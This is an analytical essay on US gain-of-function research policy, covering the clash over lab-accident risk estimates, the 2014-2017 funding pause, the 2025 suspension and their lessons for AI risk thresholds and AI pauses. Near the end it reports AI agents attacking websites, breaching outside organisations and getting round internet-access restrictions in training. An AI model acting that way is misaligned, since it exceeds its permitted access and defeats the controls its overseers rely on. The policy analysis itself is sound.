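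The policy still requires some weighing of risks against benefits. Researchers whose work may be DGOF or potential DGOF must complete a risk-benefit analysis with their institution before they apply for funding. Agency heads may request a faster review during an emergency or for national security, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. The new independent review body will write its own criteria, which could include a number for acceptable risk. The policy has no such number, and neither did the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024.

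### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

In December 2014, during the government's funding pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) published what they called an illustrative calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Marc Lipsitch is an epidemiologist at Harvard, and both men supported the pause. They estimated the risk from making bird flu viruses that spread easily by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected, the chance that the infection starts a pandemic, and the number of people the pandemic would kill.

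They based the first on reports from American laboratories that handle select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the federal government regulates. Workers in BSL-3 laboratories had caught four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year.

*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* had used a simulation to estimate the chance that such an infection would spread widely at about 10 to 20 per cent. Simpler models gave 5 to 60 per cent, and Lipsitch and Inglesby used this wider range. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people, the range seen in earlier influenza pandemics. They put the death rate among those infected at 1 per cent for a greatly weakened virus and 60 per cent for one as lethal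 as H5N1 in its known human cases.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory-acquired infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Chance that the infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| Share of the world's population infected | 24% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% | 60 |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | About 1,700 | About 1.9 million | About 1,100 |

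Expected deaths are an average over laboratory-years. Almost all would pass without a pandemic, but in a very rare one, a pandemic might kill 17 million to 1.6 billion people. The original article misprinted these two totals as 2 million and 1.4 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby*, corrected them to 20 million and 1.6 billion, which gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The table differs slightly because Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded at each step.

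The fatality rate accounts for most of the range. The estimate would be between about 1,700 and 32,000 expected deaths if the virus killed 1 per cent of those infected, and between about 100,000 and 1.9 million if it killed 60 per cent. Nobody can know the fatality rate before making the virus, and animal tests would give only a rough idea of it afterwards.

The accident rate is also less certain than the table's single figure suggests. Lipsitch and Inglesby offered a second source, NIAID's own BSL-3 laboratories, where workers had caught three infections in 634,500 hours, an annual risk of about 1 per cent for each full-time worker. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have an infection about once a decade, compared with once in 500 years at the rate in the table.

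Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that their estimate might be too high because most of this work takes place in laboratories with more than the usual BSL-3 precautions, and because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. They wrote that it might also be too low because they had counted infections in BSL-3 laboratories but divided by the number of laboratories at every safety level. They also left out theft and deliberate misuse.

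Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted funders to compare gain-of-function research with other uses of the same money, such as vaccine development or monitoring viruses in the wild. This is stricter than P3CO's test of alternatives, which counted another method only if it answered the same scientific question. They judged the balance of risks and benefits "evidently unfavorable" for experiments that make bird flu more transmissible, but did not specify how low the risk would have to be to change their minds.

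### Fouchier's reply

In January 2015, Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 ferret studies, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that historical averages ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. After adjusting for them, he estimated that an infection there would spread to another person less than once in 33 billion years. His figure for the chance of infection and spread is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table shows where that difference comes from and how Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) responded in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

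| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduction in risk | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, and only ten people have access to his laboratory | About 14-fold | A record of no infections does not show that the rate is this low |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10-fold | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | About 3-fold | The historical rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
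| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5-fold | The drugs might not work against a modified virus |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100-fold | 5-fold to 8-fold is more likely, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100-fold | Someone has to notice the infection before it spreads |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2-fold | This contradicts the original reason for the research |

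Fouchier reasonably objected to the averages, since a laboratory that keeps its viruses in airtight cabinets is probably safer than an ordinary one. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that risk assessors should give some credit for this. Fouchier took his figures for vaccines and drugs from clinical studies, but he had no measurement to support his tenfold reduction for laboratory precautions and acknowledged that its true size was unknown.

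His use of the infection record was weaker. If nobody has seen an event in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent. That is close to the 0.2 per cent he was trying to replace.

The largest problem with Fouchier's estimate is that several of his safeguards could fail together. A laboratory can quarantine or treat a worker only if someone notices the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, and quarantine cut the chance of spread a hundredfold in the other nine, the overall reduction would be only about ninefold. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three recent incidents at the CDC in which staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. The people who received it lacked the protections on which Fouchier's estimate depended.

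Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. That would make the experiments less risky but also less useful, because researchers had justified them as a way to learn which wild viruses might start a human pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only a quarter of the modified viruses would be dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate and still be very high, and health officials who relied on the experiments to identify dangerous strains would be wrong three times out of four.

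Fouchier called his result "negligible" and added that nature produces an influenza pandemic about every 30 years. His estimate would fall within almost any risk limit, but it rests too heavily on assumptions to be reliable. The accident rate behind Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is better supported, though the upper end of the range requires an extremely lethal virus that also spreads as well as ordinary pandemic influenza.

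### One laboratory or all of them

A risk tolerance also has to specify whose risk it limits. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, published in March 2026, cites a count of 14 laboratories working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air among mammals. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, each laboratory would have a 0.01 to 0.12 per cent chance per year of starting a pandemic. The chance that at least one of the 14 would do so over ten years is about 1.4 to 15 per cent. A funder who looked at one grant at a time might approve all of them without considering their combined risk.

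In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) argued against Fouchier while accepting his very low infection rate of one in a million per laboratory per year. Across 30 laboratories over ten years, that rate gave a 0.03 per cent chance of at least one infection. Klotz then assumed a 10 per cent chance that an infection would cause a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did, which came to 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He argued that no review board for research on human subjects would approve a project with 14 potential deaths a year.

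Klotz did not accept Fouchier's estimate of onward spread. Using that estimate too would lower the figure of 14 deaths to about 0.004 at most, so they mainly disagree about whether quarantine and treatment would stop an outbreak.

His comparison with a review board is the closest anyone in this exchange came to stating a limit, but it is not exact. A board that approved 14 deaths would expect people to die every year, whereas Klotz's figure represents a one in 10 million chance each year that 140 million people die. Some people would consider these equally bad, but others would think the second much worse because society might not recover from it. A tolerance stated only in expected deaths does not distinguish between them, so drafters should specify both a probability and a severity.

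### The Gryphon analysis and the NSABB's answer

During the pause, the government asked for an independent estimate. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported that NIH awarded a $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland. Casagrande (2016) presented the results to the NSABB that January in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team had spent eight months on a quantitative study of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" study of theft and misuse, and a separate assessment of benefits.

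The team estimated how the risk from modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses differs from that of the wild viruses laboratories already study. This avoids some of the disagreement over accident rates, because an error that affects both estimates partly cancels out. But the comparison cannot show whether the original risk was acceptable, and doubling a 1 in 50,000 chance of a pandemic adds much less danger than doubling a 1 in 1,000 chance.

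The added risk depended on the virus and the trait that researchers changed, so Gryphon gave no single verdict on gain-of-function research. It also found that human error was the main source of accidents. People fail more often than equipment does, and spills and needle injuries usually begin with a mistake. This counts against Fouchier's confidence in airtight cabinets, although his laboratory also had rules meant to reduce human error.

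*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws an absolute figure from Gryphon's report: a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance each year (1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000) that an accident in this type of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so including it would double the figure. If the United States did a quarter of this research worldwide, the global risk would be four times the doubled figure, or 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year.

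These figures are far above Fouchier's and overlap with his critics' estimates. Gryphon's high estimate is 50 times its low one, a wide range but much narrower than the gap between Fouchier and Lipsitch. The benefits were still not measured in the same units as the risks. Officials could compare one virus with another, but they could not subtract expected deaths from a judgement that an experiment might help with vaccines.

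The NSABB had to turn this evidence into advice. The discussion questions in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Studies* (2016) covered the strengths of the analysis, which studies caused the greatest concern, and whether the analysts had overstated or understated anything, but not how much risk was acceptable. According to *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016), many speakers at the January meeting implored the board to be precise, for example by naming experiments that scientists should or should not do.

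NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead at all because their potential benefits did not justify their potential risks. The board set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and left the decision to reviewers of individual proposals. Its principles for those reviews became the basis of P3CO's criteria.

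*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned for the same process, similarly offered a way to place studies on a spectrum from most to least acceptable, without a numerical cut-off. The board therefore had a quantitative estimate and an ethical framework, but nobody had told it to combine them into a limit.

### Risk thresholds for AI

AI researchers have gone further in proposing numerical tolerances. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly set the maximum acceptable risk. For example, a developer might promise that its model will not increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

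Koessler and her colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they concern the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. In the long run, they thought, regulators should set acceptable levels of risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also wanted developers to state how much risk they would tolerate and then translate that into measurable limits on capabilities and standards for safeguards.

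That translation requires a model of how a capability leads to harm. Righetti (2025) built one at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers only "lone wolf" attacks, in which an individual or very small group tries to start an epidemic. Like Lipsitch and Inglesby, Righetti multiplied a chain of estimates: how many people could make a virus, how many of them would be stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

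Righetti considered a future AI system that passed two tests. In a controlled trial, it would raise the share of science and engineering graduates able to make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. Expert judges would also rate the attack plans it helped to produce as satisfactory. Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90 per cent range for the 14,000 figure was 1,200 to 305,000.

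Six subject-matter experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of expected deaths with the AI system was 8,000, with a range of 550 to 250,000. They agreed much more closely than Fouchier and his critics did, but they had seen Righetti's numbers and may have started from them.

As a simplified example of how a regulator could use such a model, suppose the regulator will accept 6,000 additional expected deaths a year, and that deaths rise in proportion to the number of graduates the system helps. Righetti's central estimate is 12,000 additional deaths for 10 percentage points of uplift, so the limit would be 5 points. If the regulator instead used the pessimistic end of his range, about 300,000 deaths, the limit would be 0.2 points, which no trial of a practical size could detect. The choice of estimate changes the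 capability threshold 25-fold, so a regulator who announced only the acceptable number of deaths would leave the threshold largely undecided.

Righetti converted the 12,000 additional deaths into about $100 billion of damage a year and argued that this would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's figure sets how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely. Comparing it with an annual average is reasonable, though a company could instead ask how likely a single $100 billion disaster is.

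In practice, developers have mostly kept to capability thresholds that depend on words such as "significant". This is close to P3CO's approach, which relies on judgement without an agreed amount of acceptable risk.

### Whether a number is out of reach

The dispute over H5N1 seems to support the view that numerical tolerances can't be set for new and catastrophic risks. Experts who started from the same accident reports reached estimates that differed by a factor of 40 million, and the most important input, the virus's lethality in people, was unknown.

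But deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgement, and a government can make it before anyone has a good estimate of the risk. Uncertainty then matters only if the limit falls within the range of plausible estimates. If the United States had decided to accept no more than a 1 in 1 million chance per year of a pandemic from such research, Gryphon's whole range would have been too high, and if it had accepted 1 in 100, the whole range would have been low enough. Officials would have been unsure only if the limit had been between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000.

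No American policymaker tried and failed to set a numerical risk tolerance, so the biological case does not show that one is unattainable. Any tolerance would need a rule about whose estimate counts, however, because Fouchier's figure would have met all three of these limits.

The objection is stronger for deliberate misuse, which is the main concern about AI and biological weapons. Accident rates come from records, however incomplete, but attacks of the kind Righetti modelled are so rare that he had to rely on case studies, comparisons with other fields and expert judgement. Gryphon's study of misuse was only semi-quantitative. AI developers who want to set a risk tolerance may find it easier to start with risks that are better recorded, such as some kinds of cybercrime.

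### Whether the lack of a number did harm

Others draw the opposite lesson, that the biological rules went wrong because nobody set how much risk was acceptable. Some evidence supports this. Under P3CO, the government could fund dangerous experiments if the benefits justified the risks, while the 2026 policy treats a similar category as unjustified in every case. The government published no estimate showing that the risk had grown or the benefits had shrunk, and it did not announce that it had become less willing to accept the same risk. Scientists who disagree with the change therefore have no calculation to challenge.

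A number would also have made P3CO's reviewers easier to hold to account. If they had approved one influenza study at a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic and refused another at 1 in 1 million, an outsider could have asked what extra benefit justified the higher risk.

Still, a tolerance probably would not have prevented the reversal. The COVID-19 pandemic changed how politicians and the public saw this research, and a new government could have replaced a numerical limit as easily as it replaced the policy's wording. A limit could also have done harm if reviewers had trusted a precise but poor estimate. The lack of a tolerance made the policies harder to explain and compare, but there is no good evidence that it caused an accident or allowed an experiment that a limit would have stopped.

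Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that people with no stake in the result should direct the risk assessment. Fouchier worked on these viruses and disclosed a related patent, and his critics had publicly argued against the experiments. AI developers have a similar stake when they estimate the risk from their own models, because a low estimate lets them release a product. If a regulator sets a numerical limit on risk, it will also need someone other than the developer to estimate that risk.

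## The 2014–2017 funding pause as a precedent for pausing AI

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. People who want to pause AI can cite this as a precedent, since a government halted research that many scientists valued because it was worried about what might go wrong. But the pause affected only about 20 projects, and the government later exempted more than a third of them.

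### What the government paused

The immediate cause of the pause was a run of accidents in federal laboratories. In 2014 the CDC accidentally exposed workers to anthrax and shipped a deadly influenza virus to a laboratory that had asked for a harmless strain. NIH also found vials of smallpox that had been forgotten in a freezer for 50 years, according to a New York Times report that Infowarrior reposted as *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*.

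A working group of the NSABB later pointed out that none of these accidents involved gain-of-function studies. But the accidents weakened confidence that laboratories could contain their pathogens, and an escape would do the most harm if the pathogen could start a pandemic.

On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would stop new funding for projects reasonably anticipated to make the three kinds of virus more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them by the respiratory route. Officials chose these viruses because they could spread through the air and cause a pandemic. The pause covered every influenza virus, not only the deadliest strains.

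The funding pause did not cover tests on naturally occurring viruses, unless scientists expected the tests to enhance the virus. In a November FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) also excluded computer modelling and work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

The effect on work already under way depended on how the government funded it. Researchers on federal contracts had to stop, while the government asked those on grants to stop voluntarily. But NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding as well as new awards. Since NIH usually pays long grants in yearly instalments, a researcher who ignored the request risked losing the next one. NIH still accepted applications for the paused kinds of research, and its staff could steer a project towards experiments that the pause did not cover.

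The government also encouraged researchers without federal money to join the pause. The announcement gave it no power over them and set out no way to check whether they had stopped.

Official counts of the affected projects differ. NIH first identified 18, and its infectious-disease institute sent letters about them to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Seven of the 18 received exemptions, according to another report by the same agency. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then NIH director, put the totals at 21 projects and 10 exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH had called its first list provisional, which may explain the difference. On either count, 11 projects received no exemption.

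The head of the funding agency could grant an exemption only by finding in writing that the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Scientists who studied MERS had a strong case. The disease was still spreading, and they wanted to study it in a small laboratory animal, which could require adapting the virus to that animal. According to KBIA (2014), Matthew Frieman, a MERS researcher at the University of Maryland, told the NSABB that this was potentially the worst time for a pause. Of the ten exemptions Collins counted, five went to MERS projects and five to influenza projects.

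The pause caused confusion in its first days. At the same meeting, influenza researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry said her stop-work order also covered surveillance of circulating viruses, which the government later said it had not meant to interrupt. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the H5N1 ferret studies, had to suspend further transmission studies that the government had approved. He told NPR (2014) that he did not know what else critics could want after a year-long voluntary moratorium and the new rules that followed.

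Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, objected that the viruses he had adapted to mice were less able to infect human cells, and so safer. He stopped the experiments anyway because NIH had asked him to, according to WFDD.

### How the pause ended

The government tied the pause to a review from the start. The NSABB would draft recommendations, the National Academies would hold a conference about them, and the government would then adopt a policy on gain-of-function research. The government planned to complete this process in less than a year.

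| Stage | Planned time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| NSABB completes its recommendations | 6 months | About 19 months |
| Government adopts a policy | 3 months | About 8 months for White House guidance, then 11 for the P3CO framework |
| Whole pause | Less than 12 months | 38 months |

The review took longer than planned partly because it became more thorough. The National Academies held two public meetings instead of one, and NIH commissioned an ethical analysis and the risk-benefit study by Gryphon Scientific. The NSABB's final advice was originally due by May 2015, but the board took until then just to decide how Gryphon should carry out its study.

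The last 11 months of the pause are harder to justify on those grounds. The White House published guidance in January 2017 on how departments should review enhanced pathogens, but the pause stayed in place until the health department turned that guidance into a six-page framework. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) appeared on 19 December, the same day as the framework.

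Funding could therefore restart once a policy existed. The government had not promised to wait until accidents became rarer, or until Gryphon's estimate of the risk fell below some limit. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see whether the framework worked as intended before the pause ended (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

Collins played down the change. NIH had continued to assess and fund some of the experiments during the pause, so he called the new policy "just a way of regularizing the process". Critics objected to it for that reason, because many of them had hoped that three years of review would end with some of the research ruled out. Marc Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" but thought a proper review should disallow experiments to create enhanced viruses.

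### The suspension of 2025

The second federal halt began with the executive order of 5 May 2025. Two days later NIH announced that it would not consider new awards for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June it said it would also suspend existing awards (Britschgi 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). In July NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments.

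This was about twice the number in 2014, but critics who sided with the administration disliked the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that they thought posed little risk to the public, and almost no virology. Richard Ebright, who had praised the order, believed that the staff who managed NIH's virology grants had failed to report the relevant projects, and that dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been on the list. His accusation is not an established fact, and some of the studies may not have met the definition, which is ambiguous.

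Under the 2026 policy, the U.S. government will keep the suspension in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up an independent review body. NIH gives agencies 90 days from the policy's date (until 18 October 2026) to create the body and 120 days (until 17 November 2026) to publish the guidance. The policy itself is inconsistent about the guidance deadline, since one passage allows 180 days, or until mid-January 2027.

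| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Enhancement of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | DGOF research on any biological agent |
| Projects NIH identified | 18 at first, 21 by a later count | 40 |
| Existing grants | Voluntary pause, with no continuation funding | Suspended |
| Condition for ending | A new policy | Agency guidance and a working review body |
| What follows | Case-by-case review | A ban on funding DGOF research, and review of borderline projects |

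The 2025 condition for restarting research improves on the earlier one because it requires someone to be in place to do the reviews, but it still requires no evidence that the reviews work. The government will also no longer fund projects found to be DGOF, even after the suspension ends. A researcher whose grant NIH suspended in 2025 therefore could not know whether the project was delayed or over, whereas in 2014 a researcher could reasonably treat the halt as a delay.

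### The argument for pausing AI

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter mentioned gain-of-function research only in a footnote, but the implied argument is that AI developers could live with a pause because biologists did. The US government paused funding for research whose supporters considered it important, used the time to work out rules, and then let the research resume, and the pause did not destroy the field.

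The example fits the letter's terms for a pause less well. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories did not act quickly. The biological pause was public, and a government imposed it, but it did not bind laboratories that used money from other sources, and nobody was responsible for verifying what those laboratories did.

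Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme later that year in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause their own related work. They would then analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or law.

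The 2014 pause is an awkward precedent for this scheme because accidents in unrelated work prompted it. The influenza researchers' voluntary moratorium of 2012 is closer, since a worrying result in two laboratories led others to stop similar experiments. The federal pause is more useful as evidence of what happens when someone other than the researchers decides. Alaga and Schuett recognised that an agreement among competing companies might break antitrust law. The US government didn't face that problem in 2014 and didn't need the laboratories to agree.

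By 2026 some AI companies were calling for restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

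Pacing would mean developers slowing down together, possibly for years, whereas the 2014 biological pause completely stopped one kind of experiment and left the rest of virology alone. The 2014 case provides no evidence about whether rivals can agree on a speed.

### How much research stopped

Kawaoka and Baric both suspended experiments they wanted to do, even though they thought the pause was wrong. This makes the pause a more useful precedent for AI, because a halt that affected only work nobody cared about would prove very little.

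The US government could pause the research easily because it was funding it. It needed no new law or inspectors, and within days of the announcement researchers had orders to stop work. The companies that train the largest AI models are funded mainly by investors and customers, so withholding research grants would barely slow them down. To pause their work, the government would need either their consent or legal powers that it did not need in 2014.

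The biological pause was also weakest for work outside the federal system. The private sector does about a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States, according to a Gryphon estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service, though much of that research would never have met the definition of the paused work. The NSABB's working group advised in 2016 that oversight should cover all gain-of-function research of concern in the United States or by American companies, whoever funded it. Lipsitch wanted the moratorium itself to cover privately funded research, but the government adopted neither proposal.

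The pause could also apply to research abroad if the United States funded it. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory is in Rotterdam, had proposals for further bird flu studies put on hold after they had been approved. Foreign laboratories with other funders could continue their work. Whether the pause should have covered an NIH-funded coronavirus study in Wuhan is still disputed.

Defenders of the pause can fairly reply that it was deliberately narrow. The government wanted to stop a small group of experiments while it reviewed them, and it had good reasons to let vaccine research and surveillance continue. The exemptions may also have made the pause easier to sustain. Without them, officials would have had to defend blocking work on MERS during an outbreak, and might have abandoned the pause entirely.

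That reply defends the government's decision, but it narrows the precedent. The 2023 letter called for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which was the main commercial activity of several companies. An AI pause modeled on the 2014 one would cover only a particular form of training or a particular capability, such as teaching models to break into computer networks, and leave other development alone. Someone would also have to decide which projects it covered, and that decision might not be trusted. In the 2025 suspension, NIH relied on its own staff to identify the work, and the administration's allies did not believe the result.

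### What the review produced

The pause did lead to a review, which was better than its critics sometimes admit. It produced a public 1,000-page analysis of risks and benefits, two open conferences, and successive drafts of the board's advice, with time for outsiders to object. Much of the later argument about acceptable risk relies on material that would probably not exist if the government had asked for advice while continuing to fund the research.

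It is less clear whether the government used what it learned. The NSABB working group recommended that officials consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents, because the lack of such data had made the risk hard to estimate. Nine years later, the Congressional Research Service found that no single repository held this information. The health department was the only part of the government to release a review process in response to the 2017 guidance, but it was also the only one to report funding such research.

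The rules that ended the pause also covered much less research than the pause had. The pause covered experiments likely to increase either the harm a pathogen caused or its transmissibility, while the P3CO framework covered only pathogens with high levels of both. The framework applied to all pathogens rather than just three kinds, but an experiment that made a mild influenza virus modestly more harmful or transmissible could fall within the pause and outside the review. This may be one reason the department later reviewed so few proposals.

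Permanent rules can reasonably be narrower than a pause, because officials impose the pause before they know where the danger lies. But outsiders could not tell whether the review had narrowed the category because the evidence supported it or because researchers were tired of waiting. The framework did not explain what should happen to each of the paused projects, and Inglesby and Lipsitch both said that everything depended on how the reviews would work in practice.

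An AI pause tied only to completing a review would carry the same risk. Six months is a short time to write safety standards for an industry. If a six-month pause overran in the same proportion as the gain-of-function funding pause, it would last about 19 months, and developers would press hard for any document that let them restart.

### Whether the field survived

Gain-of-function research survived the pause. On the day the pause ended, Kawaoka said his team would propose experiments it had been unable to do. The team had spent part of the pause studying the same question in a system without live virus, so the pause had redirected his work without ending it. Fouchier hoped to resubmit his proposals.

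Survival is a low standard, though, and how much harm the pause did is unknown. Kawaoka had warned that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, described colleagues whose work had been in limbo and the time they had spent justifying it. Neither could point to a particular vaccine that had been delayed. Supporters of the pause cannot name an accident it prevented either, but they shouldn't be expected to, because there were so few projects and accidents are so rare.

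Virologists also had less to lose from waiting than AI companies would. A laboratory that resumed its experiments in 2018 could still publish the results, and many of its American competitors had stopped as well. A company that stopped training for 38 months while others continued would probably have no competitive model left. A pause by one developer would therefore harm that developer much more than the biological case suggests, while a pause by all developers would be closer to the biological case. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

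### The AI training pauses of 2026

Two AI developers stopped some of their training in 2026, so proof that training can stop no longer has to come from biology. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software on their own, attacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*.

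Anthropic found that its models had breached outside organisations during faulty security tests. It then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to earlier incidents and reported that OpenAI would resume only when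 it was confident it had additional safeguards. News followed within days that the company had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Containment failures prompted these pauses, as they did the one in 2014. In both cases, the people in charge stopped risky work because they no longer trusted the barriers around it. The AI companies had the better reason, since their failures happened in the same kind of activity that they paused. The accidents in 2014 had involved ordinary pathogens, but the pause covered gain-of-function research.

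The conditions for restarting are almost opposites. The US government had to adopt a policy before it could release money. Anyone could see whether it had done so, but the policy might be too weak to make the research safer. OpenAI's condition in September concerned safety directly, a connection Inglesby had found lacking in 2017. But it depends on the company's confidence in its own safeguards, and OpenAI loses money and time while it remains unsure. Outsiders who learn that training has resumed will know that OpenAI became confident, but not whether that confidence was justified.

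Alaga and Schuett's proposal offers part of a remedy. Developers would resume only after reaching safety thresholds, which they could write down before a pause began. For an escape like the one in September, the threshold might be that a separate team had tried for two weeks to get an agent past the new restrictions and failed. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could then check the result, if the companies let them see both the failed and the successful attempts and agreed beforehand not to restart without their approval.

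## Who decides, who is covered and what happens to violators

Critics have long said that the American rules on dangerous research were weakly enforced, and the record supports much of that criticism. The federal reviewers saw only four proposals, of which they turned down two, and they had no authority over privately funded work. In the best-known case of a broken grant condition, more than five years passed between a missed report and the final penalty.

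### A proposal's route through P3CO

Suppose that in 2019 a virologist asked NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, for money to study how bird flu might spread between mammals. Outside scientists would first judge the proposal's scientific merit. If NIAID was considering funding it, a programme officer would check whether it might involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP), and a NIAID committee would decide whether to refer the proposal to the health department, HHS.

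The researcher could still avoid departmental review at this stage. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) explains that the NIAID committee set out options that included removing or modifying the risky work and submitting a new proposal.

If the researcher proceeded, the proposal, a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks went to a review group coordinated by the department's emergency-preparedness agency. The group applied the framework's eight criteria and sent NIAID a recommendation, which NIAID did not have to follow. HHS officials told GAO that the National Security Council had settled this point while the White House was drafting its 2017 guidance, by determining that only the funding agency had the authority to award money and attach conditions to it.

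NIAID then made the decision, reported it to the review group and the White House science office, and monitored the research. It therefore controlled both the start and the end of the process. A departmental reviewer who suspected that NIAID had overlooked a dangerous proposal had no power to require a review of it.

### What the reviewers decided

HHS lists every project that the group reviewed under the framework.

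| Referred | Project | Reviewers' decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019 |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | ePPP work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other work |
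| 2024 | Mainly ePPP work, on a subject HHS has not disclosed | ePPP work not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of it |

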